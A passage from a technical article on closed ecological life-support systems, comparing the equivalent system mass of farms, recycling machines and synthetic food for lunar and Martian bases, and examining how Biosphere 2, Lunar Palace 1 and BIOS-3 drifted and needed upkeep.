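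| Equipment and the water in it, tonnes | 2.7 | 15.7 |
| With the outer structure, tonnes | 6.7 | 35 |
| Supplies, kg per person per day | 6.7 | 12.0 |

The larger system grows more food but needs more supplies, because its crops greatly increase the amount of water to be treated. The study assumes that treatment loses about 10 per cent of the water passing through it. Lunar Palace 1 later regenerated all its water, so a newer design might avoid much of this loss.

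Without any recycling, each person would need 44.6 kilograms of supplies a day. Duatis and colleagues conclude that the larger system would begin to save mass after 36 months. They seem to have divided the mass of a system for four by the saving for one:

35,000 ÷ (44.6 − 12.0) ≈ 1,070 days.

With four people, the system saves four times as much mass, and the saving equals the system's own mass after about nine months. According to the study's figures, its total mass, including supplies, always stays above that of the smaller version, which starts lighter and uses fewer supplies.

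Lamps account for most of the power. The study assumes 4.5 lamps of 400 watts for each square metre of crops, nearly the same density as in NASA's chamber:

1.8 kW × 145 = 261 kW,

or 83 per cent of the total. It does not say how much light the crops would receive, so a calculation for modern LEDs has to assume a photon flux. At 600 micromoles per square metre per second, about the level in BIOS-3, lamps with an efficacy of 4.2 micromoles per joule would draw

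600 × 145 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 21,000 watts.

The table compares this with other ways of lighting the same area. The 130-kilowatt figure comes from an earlier design that used LEDs from about 2005.

| Lighting for 145 m² | Lamps, kW | Whole system, kW | Whole system per person, kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps in the 2009 study | 261 | 316 | 79 |
| Earlier LED design | 130 | 185 | 46 |
| Modern LEDs, 1,000 micromoles | 35 | 89 | 22 |
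| Modern LEDs, 600 micromoles | 21 | 76 | 19 |
| Sunlight only | 0 | 55 | 14 |

Modern lamps therefore cut the total by about three quarters. The crop chamber's equipment list includes no chiller, and removing the lamps' heat would take extra power equal to a quarter to a third of what the lamps use. The crop area, however, is generous at 91 square metres per person for a full diet, about twice what Lunar Palace 1 would have needed. The 145-square-metre figure comes from the same earlier design, which used that area to grow 40 per cent of the food for six people.

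With efficient lamps, the remaining 55 kilowatts becomes the larger part of the total. In the 5 per cent version it divides as follows:

| Equipment | Peak power, kW |
|---|---|
| Compartment I, breaking down solid waste | 10.0 |
| Compartment II, purple bacteria | 8.0 |
| Compartment III, making nitrate | 5.3 |
| Compartment IVa, cyanobacteria | 12.8 |
| Shared equipment, mainly a steam generator | 10.6 |
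| Water treatment | 6.3 |
| Air treatment | 2.2 |

The first three compartments and the shared equipment add up to 34 kilowatts, or 8.5 per person, compared with the 5 kilowatts or so of modern lighting that a full diet needs. This total is a poor measure of what recycling waste consumes, because it adds up the maximum ratings of laboratory equipment as if everything ran at once. The 10-kilowatt steam generator, for example, is for sterilising the reactors, which does not happen continuously. Each of the four microbial reactors also has its own 1.5-kilowatt gas analyser, and Duatis and colleagues estimate that switching to a spaceflight model could save 5 kilowatts. They expect equipment built for space to use about half as much power overall, and average use to be well below the peak.

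A simple calculation shows how large the gap can be. Compartment I has two heaters with a combined rating of 4.4 kilowatts. In the larger design, 70 litres of waste and water enter it each day. Warming that from 20 to 55 °C, a typical temperature for heat-loving bacteria, takes

70 × 4,184 × 35 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 120 watts,

or 30 watts per person, plus whatever heat escapes from the tank. The bacteria in compartments I and III get their energy from the waste itself and need no light. Only the purple bacteria do, and their lamps account for 4.9 of compartment II's 8 kilowatts. The newer electrolysis cell does without them.

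Recycling waste therefore probably uses little energy compared with growing food under lamps. This engineering estimate is based on equipment ratings and basic physics, and a metered run of the whole loop would be better evidence. The equipment and the work of keeping several hundred parts running are likely to be larger burdens than the energy.

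## Equivalent system mass: comparing machines with gardens

A recycling system has mass, fills space, draws power, gives off heat and takes up people's time. To compare it with stored food, NASA uses equivalent system mass, which converts all of these burdens into kilograms launched from Earth. Stored food and machines for air and water have a lower equivalent system mass than a farm for at least the first few years of a mission. Some of the reasons apply only to spaceflight, so the ranking can change for systems built on the ground.

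### The formula

NASA issued guidelines for the measure in 2003. Miyajima, in *Study of the Lunar Farming System*, sets out the formula, which in slightly simplified form is

ESM = M + (V × Veq) + (P × Peq) + (C × Ceq) + (CT × D × CTeq) + (L × D)

M is the mass of the equipment in kilograms, V the pressurised volume it fills in cubic metres, P its power in kilowatts and C the heat to be removed, also in kilowatts. CT is the crew's working time in hours per year, L the mass of supplies and spare parts per year, and D the length of the mission in years. The full version also multiplies M and L by allowances for racks and packaging.

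The terms marked "eq" are conversion factors, each giving the mass of the infrastructure that provides one unit of a resource. *Advanced Life Support Research and Technology Development Metric* (Hanford, 2004) gives the example of a nuclear reactor that weighs 8,708 kilograms and delivers 100 kilowatts, so every kilowatt a machine draws adds 87 kilograms to its equivalent system mass. The next table gives Miyajima's factors for the Moon and the factors for Mars used in *Influence of crop cultivation conditions on space greenhouse equivalent system mass* (Zabel, 2020). Both sets predate NASA's 2022 revision of its planning document.

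| One unit of | Moon, kg | Mars, kg |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (m³) | 9.16 | 215.5 |
| Power (kW) | 76 | 87 |
| Cooling (kW) | 102 | 146 |
| Crew time (hour) | Varies with the time available | 0.465 |

The volume factors differ so much because Miyajima assumes inflatable modules shielded with lunar soil, while the Mars figure includes radiation shielding brought from Earth. On both the Moon and Mars, removing a kilowatt of heat requires more equivalent mass than generating a kilowatt of electricity.

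By Zabel's figures, one square metre of greenhouse on Mars under bright LEDs has an initial equivalent system mass of about 573 kilograms. The equipment itself weighs 101.5 kilograms, less than a fifth of the total. Its volume of 1.03 cubic metres adds 222 kilograms, its power demand of 1.07 kilowatts adds 93, and removing the same amount of heat adds 156. The 13 hours of work it needs each year add only 6 kilograms a year.

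### The space station's machines

Any garden has to compete with the equipment already working on the International Space Station. The station's carbon dioxide reactor can recover at most half of the oxygen the crew breathe, and replacing the rest requires water from other sources.

Water recovery is higher. Distilling urine leaves a salty brine, and drying it brings water closure to about 97 per cent, according to mceglowski's *A Primer on Long-Duration Life Support*. Recovering the water in faeces would raise it to nearly 98 per cent, NASA's target for Mars. Most of the remaining water is lost in discarded wet wipes and food packaging. *Numerical constraints on the size of generation ships* (2019) lists smaller losses, including moisture in air that escapes through airlocks and water that carbon dioxide filters remove.

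The machines are light compared with the supplies they replace. Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, has written several critiques of how the agency compares life-support systems. Jones, in *The Impact of Lower Launch Cost on Space Life Support*, gives these masses for each crew member the station's equipment can support:

| Equipment | kg per person |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide removal | 50.3 |
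| Water filtration | 47.6 |
| Oxygen generation | 16.1 |
| Urine processing | 16.0 |
| Carbon dioxide reduction | 4.5 |
| Total | 134.5 |

Without recycling, each person would need 7.88 kilograms a day of oxygen, water and carbon dioxide absorbent, including tanks and canisters. The recycling machines weigh as much as 17 days of these supplies. Jones notes that the machines' power, cooling and housing can add several times their mass. Even a total of five times the machines' mass would equal less than three months of supplies.

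Miyajima's equipment list implies that station-type machines for air and water would draw about 5.4 kilowatts for six people, or 0.9 kilowatts per person. Oxygen generation would take 3.4 kilowatts of that. The station's own life-support equipment draws about 5.3 kilowatts on average.

Miyajima allows 4.1 tonnes a year for the six people's food, which still has to come from Earth. That is more than the launch mass of all their life-support equipment.

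### A farm for six people on the Moon

Miyajima designed a lunar farm for a working group of Japan's space agency and compared it with stored food and station-type machines. Each person has 80 square metres of crops, half of it rice and most of the rest soybeans. The crops provide about 2,440 of the 2,650 kilocalories each person eats a day, and the rest comes from 50 grams of animal protein brought from Earth. In the most compact version, the rice and soybeans grow on three layers of shelves. A nuclear reactor supplies the power, and 90 per cent of the farm work is automated.

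| | Machines and stored food, kg | Farm, kg |
|---|---|---|
| ESM at the start | 3,631 | 61,503 |
| ESM added each year | 10,303 | 4,452 |

The farm costs far more at first but adds less each year. It becomes cheaper once the yearly savings have repaid the difference:

(61,503 − 3,631) ÷ (10,303 − 4,452) ≈ 9.9 years.

The same calculation gives about 12 years with two layers of rice and soybeans, and about 27 with one layer. If the comparison counted only equipment and supplies, the three-layer farm would overtake in about two years, so most of the delay comes from power, cooling and volume.

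The farm's starting total breaks down as follows:

| Part of the starting ESM | kg |
|---|---|
| Growing equipment | 7,656 |
| Inflatable shell | 5,664 |
| Volume, 622 m³ | 5,697 |
| Power, 375 kW | 28,510 |
| Cooling, 109 kW | 11,119 |
| All other life support | 2,857 |

The mass counted for volume is that of an inflatable shell already on the list, so the starting total seems to include the shell twice. The design also provides cooling for only a fifth of the lamps' power, although nearly all of that power becomes heat that a sealed module on the Moon must get rid of. Correcting both raises the starting total to 83 tonnes and delays the break-even point to nearly 14 years.

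Miyajima also sizes the reactor to run all the lamps at once, a third assumption that works strongly against the farm. The lamps run for only eight hours a day and a reactor produces power around the clock, so a grower could light a third of the crops at a time and need only a third as much lighting power. The lamps emit 1.66 micromoles of photons per joule, compared with 4.2 for the best lamp on sale. The table applies these changes one after another. The last two rows use the best lamps with the lowest and highest estimates of the mass of a lunar power supply, 29 and 749 kilograms per kilowatt.

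| Version of the farm | Power, kW | Starting ESM, tonnes | Years to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Miyajima calculated it | 375 | 61.5 | 9.9 |
| Shell counted once, all heat removed | 375 | 83.0 | 13.6 |
| Lamps lit in three shifts | 153 | 43.5 | 6.8 |
| Best current lamps | 86 | 31.6 | 4.8 |
| Best lamps, cheapest power | 86 | 27.5 | 4.1 |
| Best lamps, most expensive power | 86 | 89.7 | 14.7 |

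Better lamps and sensible scheduling therefore cut the wait by nearly two thirds. A lighter power source then makes little difference, because cooling still adds 102 kilograms per kilowatt. A heavy power source, such as a solar plant with enough storage for the two-week lunar night, cancels the gain.

The yearly savings may also be overestimated. Miyajima calculates labour from floor area, so stacking the crops cuts the farm work by about 60 per cent, although the number of plants stays the same. The farm also has a washing machine, which reduces clothing deliveries, while the rival design has none. If the stacked farm needed as much labour as the single-layer one and both designs could wash clothes, the 4.8 years would rise to almost nine. The published totals also appear to leave out the rival design's oxygen generator, but adding its roughly 850 kilograms would bring the date forward by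 only a few months.

A crew staying two or three years should therefore bring its food, and a base meant to last several decades should grow it. For missions lasting about 4 to 15 years, the better choice depends on the reactor, the lamps and how much of the farm work machines can do.

### Brighter light and smaller greenhouses

Lighting has long dominated such comparisons. In *A Re-evaluation of Plant Lighting for a Bioregenerative Life Support System* (1996), Drysdale and Sager found that electric lighting could account for more than 35 per cent of a lunar system's equivalent mass. Power and cooling for the lamps make up 52 per cent of the farm's starting total in Miyajima's original figures, and about a quarter with the best lamps, lit in shifts and fully cooled.

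Drysdale and Sager also considered collecting sunlight and piping it to the plants through optical fibres. This saved mass on the Moon mainly because electric lamps are hard to cool during the lunar day.

Zabel found that dimming the lamps to save power usually raises the total equivalent system mass. Zabel used a computer model based on experiments with nine crops to calculate how much area each needs at different light levels, and then calculated the equivalent system mass on Mars. The results below are for one kilogram of dry bean plants per 68-day crop. The last column, calculated from Zabel's figures, is the power of the lamps while they are on.

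| Photon flux, µmol/m² a second | Area, m² | ESM, kg | Lamp power, kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.7 | 1,244 | 0.34 |
| 400 | 1.3 | 649 | 0.34 |
| 600 | 0.9 | 480 | 0.35 |
| 800 | 0.75 | 408 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 377 | 0.41 |

Using the brightest light instead of the dimmest raises lamp power by about a fifth but cuts the growing area by three quarters. Each square metre saved also reduces the shelves, shielded volume and 0.44 kilowatts of power needed for equipment other than lamps, so total equivalent system mass falls by 70 per cent. Six of the nine crops did best at the brightest level tested. White potatoes, sweet potatoes and peanuts did best at about 800 micromoles and grew little faster in brighter light.

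The model includes plant mass but not flavour. Zabel warns that strong light can make lettuce tough and bitter, so a grower might use weaker light and a larger greenhouse to produce leaves that people will eat.

### The launch mass of synthetic food

Making food with microbes or chemistry takes much less equipment than farming. García Martínez and colleagues compared five ways to feed five people on a three-year trip to Mars. They multiplied each total by a location factor of 14.1 to account for the extra fuel needed to carry a payload to Mars instead of low Earth orbit. The last column shows the totals without that factor.

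| Food | ESM, tonnes | Without location factor, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen-oxidizing bacteria | 11 | 0.8 |
| Chemical synthesis | 10–30 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Acetic acid from electrosynthesis | 25 | 1.8 |
| Stored food | 35 | 2.5 |
| Spirulina under lamps | 65 | 4.6 |

The figure for stored food looks too low. For five people over three years, 2.5 tonnes is about 0.45 kilograms per person per day, less than the 0.70 kilograms of dry carbohydrate needed for a day's calories by the same paper's estimate. At 2.39 kilograms a day, the planning figure for packaged food on the space station, the stored food would weigh 13 tonnes, or 184 tonnes with the location factor. It would then be the heaviest of the five options, well above even Spirulina.

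On the same basis, the equipment for the bacteria has the same equivalent system mass as about 65 days of stored food for the crew. It would start saving mass far sooner than Miyajima's farm, although the bacteria could supply less than half of anyone's diet.

The estimates for chemical synthesis are the least certain. Since nobody has designed a complete plant, García Martínez and colleagues assumed that it would weigh between 200 and 1,000 kilograms. They also left out operation, maintenance and cleaning. Power and cooling account for 43 to 73 per cent of the total, so a more efficient process would reduce it, but heavier equipment could cancel the reduction.

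### What the measure leaves out

Equivalent system mass began as a way to estimate launch costs, and its critics argue that launch cost is too narrow a basis for choosing a system. Jones (2003), in *Equivalent Mass versus Life Cycle Cost for Life Support Technology Selection*, proposes adding up the costs of development, launch and operation instead. A paper co-written by Grant Anderson of Paragon Space Development makes the same case for Mars missions.

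Jones illustrates the problem with a 10-kilogram pump that costs $1,000, plus $1 million to ship. Redesigning it to weigh 4 kilograms would cut shipping to $400,000, so the redesign is worth up to about $600,000. Development can then cost more than launch, even though the high price of launch was the reason for counting only mass.

Crew time is also hard to convert into mass. Jones objects that the formula adds kilograms for each hour of work, though nobody launches them. Adding this mass makes sense if the crew would otherwise be doing something valuable, such as research. If they have time to spare, the added mass should be zero. As maintenance approaches the total working time available, the added mass grows without limit.

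The formula also doesn't measure risk. A machine that fails without warning can score the same as one that runs for years, unless the analyst adds the mass of enough spares. Jones suggests multiplying the expected benefit by the probability of success, then dividing by the cost. But this gives an average, which is a poor guide for an oxygen supply because extra oxygen one week can't make up for having none the week before.

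Jones also cites a warning that the method is accurate only to within an order of magnitude early in a project. By that standard, the lunar farm calculation is too imprecise to show whether a farm takes five years or ten to save as much equivalent mass as it adds. The difference between bacterial food and crops is larger. The bacteria need about 0.16 tonnes per person without the location factor, while the improved lunar farm and its other life support need more than 5. These figures cover different equipment and destinations, but correcting for that is unlikely to close the roughly thirtyfold gap.

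NASA used the measure mainly to track research. Hanford divides the equivalent mass of a system built from space station technology by that of one built from the best technology under development. For 2004 the ratio was 2.03 for an orbiting station and 1.62 for a Mars mission, so the newer equipment would have cut the total by half for the station and by almost two fifths for the Mars mission. The calculation left out dry food for both systems, so it did not count any mass saved by growing food.

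In the later paper on launch costs, Jones shows that a change in launch price can reverse a ranking. The Space Shuttle cost about $54,500 per kilogram to low Earth orbit, compared with about $2,720 for SpaceX's Falcon 9. Jones calculates that at the lower price, delivering water and oxygen costs less than developing and running recycling machines like those on the space station, even for a long-term Moon base. Recycling still saves most of the mass, but for a few astronauts the savings no longer cover the cost of development. If a builder made thousands of copies of an existing design, the development cost per copy would be very small.

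### Building on the ground

Kilograms are not a useful unit for a system built on Earth, because nothing has to be launched. A tonne of concrete and a tonne of electronics add the same mass to a rocket, but they take very different amounts of energy and labour to make. Each term in the formula therefore needs a local price instead of a mass equivalent.

Enclosing a given volume takes much less material on Earth than in space. Even if the outside air were unfit to breathe, it would still press on the walls, so a sealed building would not need to be a pressure vessel. Nor would it need shielding against cosmic radiation as long as the atmosphere remained. Cooling also takes less equipment, because a builder can use outside air or a river, as the BIOS-3 team did, instead of large radiators. That advantage would shrink if the surroundings became very hot.

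The amount to count for labour depends on who does the work. If the residents tend their own crops and have no other duties, it could be close to zero. If robots do the work, it is the resources needed to build and run them. Power has to be counted everywhere, because lamps draw the same electricity on Earth as on Mars, and that electricity could be used for something else.

These changes affect the choice of lighting, because Zabel's preference for very bright light comes largely from the mass counted for structure and shielded volume. If only electricity counted, the best light level for the beans would depend on how much power the fans and pumps need. If they needed 0.09 kilowatts per square metre of crop, about what Miyajima's stacked farm uses, the best level would be around 600 micromoles. If they needed almost none, it would be nearer 400, and the crop would take up twice the area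 of the brightest greenhouse.

The case for stored food changes more. Stored food does well on short missions because farms on Earth have already grown it and the formula counts only what it takes to carry it. If Earth's farms stopped producing, people would have to choose among ways of making food once existing stocks ran out. How long a farm must run before it has a lower equivalent mass than shipped food would no longer matter. Bacterial food would keep its advantage over crops because it needs less electricity and equipment.

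Building from local materials still requires heavy industrial equipment. *Mars Seed* (2026) proposes a system that uses microbes to make building material from Martian resources. A nuclear power plant makes up a third of the system's mass, and equipment to collect and convert raw materials makes up another third. The biological equipment is only about 15 per cent. The unit that uses the most power turns carbon monoxide into acetate, the same kind of product as the acetic acid from electrosynthesis, and is one of the few parts that need spares from Earth.

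Biology could have a different advantage over a long period because living things, unlike bacterial food factories, can reproduce. *A research roadmap for assessing the feasibility of warming Mars* (2026) considers greenhouses with membranes made by the organisms inside them. If each greenhouse could supply material for the next, they would take more than ten years to cover a square kilometre but would need relatively little power. Using the productivity of Arctic tundra as a rough upper limit, the roadmap estimates that a square kilometre could feed 100 people.

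That is 10,000 square metres per person, about 125 times the crop area in Miyajima's farm. Launching a greenhouse of that size would be impractical, and it would rank last by equivalent system mass. But if self-growing greenhouses work, it could be the most economical option for a builder with plenty of land, little spare electricity and decades to wait.

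## Why sealed systems drift and what upkeep they need

The costs counted so far are for a sealed system that keeps working as designed. In practice, the air, soil and living things inside tend to change, and people have to correct the changes. How much time they have depends largely on the system's buffers, the stocks of air, water, food and soil that absorb a disturbance before it harms the crew.

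### Buffers and time to failure

Earth has about 500 million cubic metres of air, measured at sea-level pressure, for each of its roughly 8.2 billion people. The first crew of Biosphere 2 had about 20,500 cubic metres each, and the four people in Lunar Palace 1 had 125 each.

An average astronaut breathes out about 0.6 cubic metres (1.08 kg) of carbon dioxide a day. The table shows how this affects each person's share of the air if nothing removes the gas and only people are breathing.

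| Per person | Earth | Biosphere 2 | Lunar Palace 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air, m³ | 500 million | 20,500 | 125 |
| Oxygen in that air | 147,000 tonnes | 4.9 tonnes | 34 kg |
| Carbon in that air, as carbon dioxide | 110 tonnes | 13 kg | 76 g |
| Rise in carbon dioxide, ppm a day | 0.001 | 30 | 4,800 |
| Time to rise by 9,000 ppm | 22,000 years | 10 months | 45 hours |

A rise of 9,000 parts per million (ppm) would take carbon dioxide from about 1,000 ppm, a good level for crops, to 10,000 ppm. Health problems begin at around that level, according to *Biosphere 2 Oxygen and other Questions* (1993), a message that Taber MacCallum, a member of the first Biosphere 2 crew, posted from inside the building.

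Small stocks can also leave plants with too little carbon dioxide. The air in Lunar Palace 1 contains only as much carbon as its crew breathe out in six hours, so fast-growing crops can soon run short. In the Test Module, a small prototype of Biosphere 2, plants sometimes drew carbon dioxide down to 200–300 ppm around midday, low enough to slow their growth.

A real failure would leave less time than the table shows, because plants and soil microbes keep respiring in the dark. *Simulation of community metabolism and atmospheric carbon dioxide and oxygen concentrations* (Engel and Odum, 1999) describes a typical day in Biosphere 2 in early 1995, when no crew lived there. Carbon dioxide rose by 775 ppm in 14 hours without enough light, or about 55 ppm an hour. In continued darkness, the rise would have reached 9,000 ppm in about a week rather than ten months. In Lunar Palace 1, the rate measured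 during power cuts gives between 29 and 36 hours instead of 45. In the 12-cubic-metre cabin of Bios-1, one person would have had about four hours if the algae had stopped working.

Earth also has the advantage of much less carbon in its plants and soils, relative to its air, than Biosphere 2 had. Earth's plants contain about as much carbon as its air, and its soils about twice as much, according to *Using a Closed Ecological System to Study Earth's Biosphere* (Nelson, Burgess and colleagues, 1993). If all this plant and soil matter decayed and none of the carbon dissolved in the sea, atmospheric carbon dioxide would roughly quadruple to 1,700 ppm, still below Biosphere 2's average in its first December. In Biosphere 2, the soil contained more than 5,000 times as much carbon as the air. The building's 39 tonnes of oxygen were enough to burn only about 15 tonnes of carbon, less than 3 per cent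 of what was in the soil.

A builder can add buffers without enclosing more air. NASA's planning figures in *Logistics Rates and Assumptions For Future Human Spaceflight Missions Beyond LEO* (Lynch, Goodliff and colleagues, 2023) allow 1.75 kg of lithium hydroxide canisters per person per day to absorb carbon dioxide, so a month's reserve for one person weighs about 52 kg. A high-pressure tank that weighs 54 kg empty holds 36 kg of oxygen, enough for one person for 40 days. Oxygen is also less urgent than carbon dioxide removal, because in Lunar Palace 1 the crew's breathing alone would take almost nine days to lower the oxygen level from 20.7 to 16 per cent.

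### How Biosphere 2 lost its oxygen

The designers of Biosphere 2 expected carbon dioxide to swing widely, but they did not expect oxygen to fall.

| Date | Oxygen, per cent |
|---|---|
| September 1991, at closure | 20.9 |
| End of January 1992 | 18 |
| September 1992 | 16.0 |
| Mid-January 1993 | 14.2–14.5 |
| After staff added oxygen | 19–19.5 |
| September 1993, end of closure | 18.3 |

Nelson and colleagues calculated that the 16 per cent oxygen level of September 1992 was equivalent to an altitude of about 3,300 metres. By the same method, 14.2 per cent is equivalent to about 4,200 metres. The geochemist Wallace Broecker, who helped investigate the oxygen loss, gives a higher figure, 17,000 feet or 5,200 metres (Broecker, in *Et tu, O2?*). That seems too high even after allowing for the building's elevation of 1,164 metres.

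The crew had less energy as the oxygen fell, according to a textbook chapter published by Macmillan. Allen and colleagues are more positive, concluding that people can stay healthy and productive with less oxygen than normal. But the project's doctors advised adding oxygen when the level fell below 14.5 per cent. Tank trucks delivered liquid oxygen, and staff fed the gas into the building over several weeks.

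About 12 tonnes of oxygen had disappeared, and at first nobody knew where it had gone. Respiration produces about one molecule of carbon dioxide for each molecule of oxygen it uses, so if respiration had used it all, the loss of 6.5 percentage points of oxygen should have added about 65,000 ppm of carbon dioxide. But MacCallum reported an average of only 3,500 ppm in January 1993, and the machine that removed carbon dioxide from the air could account for only about a fifth of the missing oxygen. The team considered two main explanations. Iron or other minerals in the soil might have been rusting, or microbes might have been consuming organic matter while something else absorbed the carbon dioxide.

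The second explanation was right. In *Oxygen Loss in Biosphere 2* (1994), Severinghaus and co-authors concluded that soil microbes were using oxygen faster than plants could replace it, while bare concrete inside the building took up the carbon dioxide. Hawkins (2023), who is building the episode into an educational simulation, explains that the two processes together made the cause hard to see. Concrete contains calcium hydroxide, which reacts with carbon dioxide to form limestone:

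Ca(OH)₂ + CO₂ → CaCO₃ + H₂O

The missing oxygen was therefore in the limestone. The investigators used carbon isotopes to help estimate how much carbon dioxide the concrete had absorbed. Allen and Nelson add that seawater and lime-rich soils absorbed some of it.

The concrete may have prevented a worse problem by absorbing carbon dioxide. Allen and Nelson attribute about 1.6 percentage points of the oxygen loss to the machine that removed carbon dioxide from the air. If the carbon dioxide from the rest of the loss had stayed in the air, its concentration would have reached about 5 per cent, five times the level at which MacCallum expected health problems.

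The soil used so much oxygen because the designers had stocked it with a lot of organic matter while the plants were still small. Broecker estimates that respiration exceeded photosynthesis by about 30 per cent. The air lost an average of 25 kg of oxygen a day, nearly four times what the eight people breathed.

A smaller imbalance can have a similar effect. Engel and Odum's measurements from early 1995 give average oxygen production of 23 grams per square metre per day and consumption of 25. Over the whole building, that difference would lower oxygen by about 0.3 percentage points a month, close to the 0.25 points a month lost during much of 1992. The daily measurements varied widely, so the match may be partly luck. By Broecker's estimate, the plants in Biosphere 2 took about a year to make as much oxygen as its air contained, while Earth's plants take about 2,000 years. An imbalance of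 a few per cent therefore matters much sooner in a small system.

### Why a leak can look like stability

A less airtight building would have concealed the problem. Dempster (2008), in *Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties*, models the oxygen level as

dC/dt = (Cₐ − C) × r + f

where C is the oxygen concentration inside, Cₐ the concentration outside, r the share of the air that leaks each day and f the change caused by processes inside. When the level stops changing, the gap between inside and outside equals the daily loss divided by the leak rate. Biosphere 2 lost about 0.014 percentage points a day. With a leak of 1 per cent a day, oxygen would have settled about 1.4 points below normal, and with 10 per cent a day only 0.14 points below. Dempster concludes that a leak of 1 per cent a day would have been enough to hide the decline.

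NASA's crop chamber at the Kennedy Space Center leaked between 1.9 and 10 per cent of its air a day, so stable air there would be weak evidence that its processes were in balance. Lunar Palace 1 leaked only 0.043 per cent a day, or about 16 per cent a year, so its air measurements are better evidence of balance or drift.

Where the outside air is breathable, a leak also helps maintain the air inside. Elsewhere, the lost air has to be replaced. Biosphere 2 leaked 10 per cent of its air a year, which is excellent for a building of its size but amounts to about 17 tonnes, or 2 tonnes per person. Lunar Palace 1's leak amounts to about 23 kg per person a year. A large volume of air gives the crew more time in an emergency, but more of it can escape.

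### Carbon dioxide, nitrous oxide and lost species

Carbon dioxide in Biosphere 2 followed the weather so closely that the crew could see passing clouds in the readings. Allen and Nelson report that when the sunlight outside reached 25 moles of photons per square metre per day, the plants took up at least as much carbon dioxide as the system released. In December 1991 sunlight averaged only 16.8 moles. Daily carbon dioxide peaks reached 2,800 ppm in the first winter and 4,200 ppm in the second.

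The removal machine was too small to stop these rises. According to MacCallum, who designed it, it could remove 100 to 200 ppm of carbon dioxide a day, while a cloudy day could add 300 to 400. It passed air through sodium hydroxide and turned the carbon dioxide into limestone. The crew planned to heat the limestone to 950 °C in summer to release the gas for the plants, but the furnace failed. The carbon and its oxygen stayed in the limestone, which made the oxygen shortage worse.

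The crew therefore relied heavily on managing the plants and soil:

- They lowered the temperature at night and largely stopped composting, to slow respiration.
- They cut grasses and other fast-growing plants so that these would regrow, and stored the cuttings dry to delay decay.
- They watered the savannah and desert for longer than planned, to keep plants growing there.
- They added sodium carbonate and bicarbonate to the ocean, because dissolved carbon dioxide made it more acidic and threatened the coral.

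Some of these measures had side effects. The extra water helped dense shrubs spread in the desert and crowd out smaller plants, especially succulents.

Nitrous oxide rose throughout the closure of Biosphere 2. In nature, ultraviolet light breaks it down high in the atmosphere, but Biosphere 2 had no stratosphere and its glass blocked more than 99 per cent of ultraviolet light. The published rates differ by a factor of ten, from about 40 ppm a year (Allen and Nelson) to 34 ppm a month (Allen and colleagues). Methane did not build up, probably because soil bacteria consumed it.

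The builders had put in about 3,000 species, expecting some to die out. By early 1993, Nelson, Burgess and colleagues reported the loss of two bird species and one coral species and a sharp fall in flying insects. Some grasses spread, although their type should have done badly in dim light and high carbon dioxide. The crew removed lobsters and large parrotfish from the ocean when the food chain came under strain, and they spent several hours a day weeding the wild areas. Nelson, Burgess and colleagues believe the building would have lost more species without this work.

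Losing a species threatens life support only if the crew depended on what it did. The crew could live without hummingbirds, but a farm that relies on insects for pollination needs either the insects or people to do the pollinating. The farm's own problems were more serious. Pests and soil disease contributed to the poorer second-year grain harvest, one plot had become too salty after 18 months, and the rice paddies were losing nitrogen to the air. Fertility elsewhere remained adequate.

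### Deliberate disturbances in Lunar Palace 1

In the 370-day experiment in Beijing, the team disturbed the system on purpose. Carbon dioxide averaged 1,241 ppm and ranged from 246 to 4,131 ppm, while oxygen stayed between 20.1 and 21.5 per cent. The plants grew in nutrient solution, vermiculite or a medium made from waste, so the facility lacked the large mass of rich soil that Biosphere 2 had.

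Crews changed over on days 60 and 260. The new crew entered through an airlock and worked alongside the old one for seven hours, which briefly doubled the number of people inside. The longer effect arose because the second group exhaled about 10 per cent more carbon dioxide than the first after moderate work. At NASA's average rate, an extra 10 per cent from four people adds about 480 ppm a day, enough to raise the level by 2,000 ppm in just over four days if nothing compensates. Carbon dioxide rose after the second group arrived and took about two months to settle. The team believe that levels above 3,000 ppm slowed the plants' growth and prolonged the rise.

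Later the researchers suppressed the growth of the wheat, which occupied more area than any other crop, and produced a second long peak in carbon dioxide. In the final month they cut the power for two, three and four hours:

| Disturbance | Effect on carbon dioxide | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| New crew on day 60 | Long peak, partly above 3,000 ppm | About two months |
| Suppressed wheat | Second long peak | About two months |
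| Power cuts of 2–4 hours | Rise of 251–312 ppm an hour, to less than 1,800 ppm | 12–24 hours |

At NASA's rate, the crew's breathing would add about 200 ppm of CO2 an hour during the power cuts, and the waste fermenter would add about 30. Plants in the dark, mealworms and microbes would account for the rest of the rise.

The team credit the system with "self-feedback adjustments", but they also report changing the hours of light and the rate of fermentation after the two long peaks. Those recoveries are therefore evidence that a crew and its operators can control such a system, but they don't show that it would have recovered unaided. The power cuts are better evidence of self-correction. Carbon dioxide was below 600 ppm when they began, and its rise probably helped the plants grow faster once the lights came back on. A four-hour cut is still a mild test, since the air would have taken more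 than a day to become dangerous.

Plants help correct an excess of carbon dioxide by absorbing it faster as its concentration rises, but only up to a limit. The Beijing team's earlier work found no further benefit to plants above 2,000 ppm. *Modeling of Gas Exchange in the BIOS‑3 Closed Ecosystem* (Saltykov, Barkhatov and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit for the wheat and vegetables in BIOS-3 at about 1,500 ppm. Yet carbon dioxide in the crew's living quarters there held steady at 10,000 to 20,000 ppm during the longest experiments. Photosynthesis could not have stabilised it directly, because those concentrations are well above the limit.

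Saltykov and colleagues built a computer model to test two other explanations for the steady carbon dioxide level. One is that the gas was much more concentrated in the living quarters than among the crops. The amount moving from the living quarters to the crops would then increase with the difference in concentration until it matched what the crew exhaled. With a difference of 1.4 percentage points, an exchange of only about 5 cubic metres of air an hour would carry away the carbon dioxide from three people. The other explanation is that breathing air with about 1.5 per cent carbon dioxide made the crew produce less of it. Either mechanism could reproduce the steady level in the model.

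If poor mixing was the cause, stronger fans would have solved the problem, but if the crew's respiration was slowing, the air was stable partly because it was affecting their bodies. Steady readings are therefore not enough to show that a system is healthy.

### Labour and repairs

Producing and preparing food took each Biosphere 2 crew member about 29 hours a week. Silverstone and Nelson report that the work took slightly less time in the second year, as the crew became more efficient and the soil became easier to work.

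The building also had 120 pumps, 50 air handlers and several miles of wiring and pipes. Allen and Nelson report that repairing and maintaining the technical systems took less than one person-week per week, or under an eighth of the crew's labour. Allen and colleagues give a limit of 10 per cent, or about 6.6 hours of each person's 66-hour week. Food and repairs together thus took roughly 36 hours per person a week.

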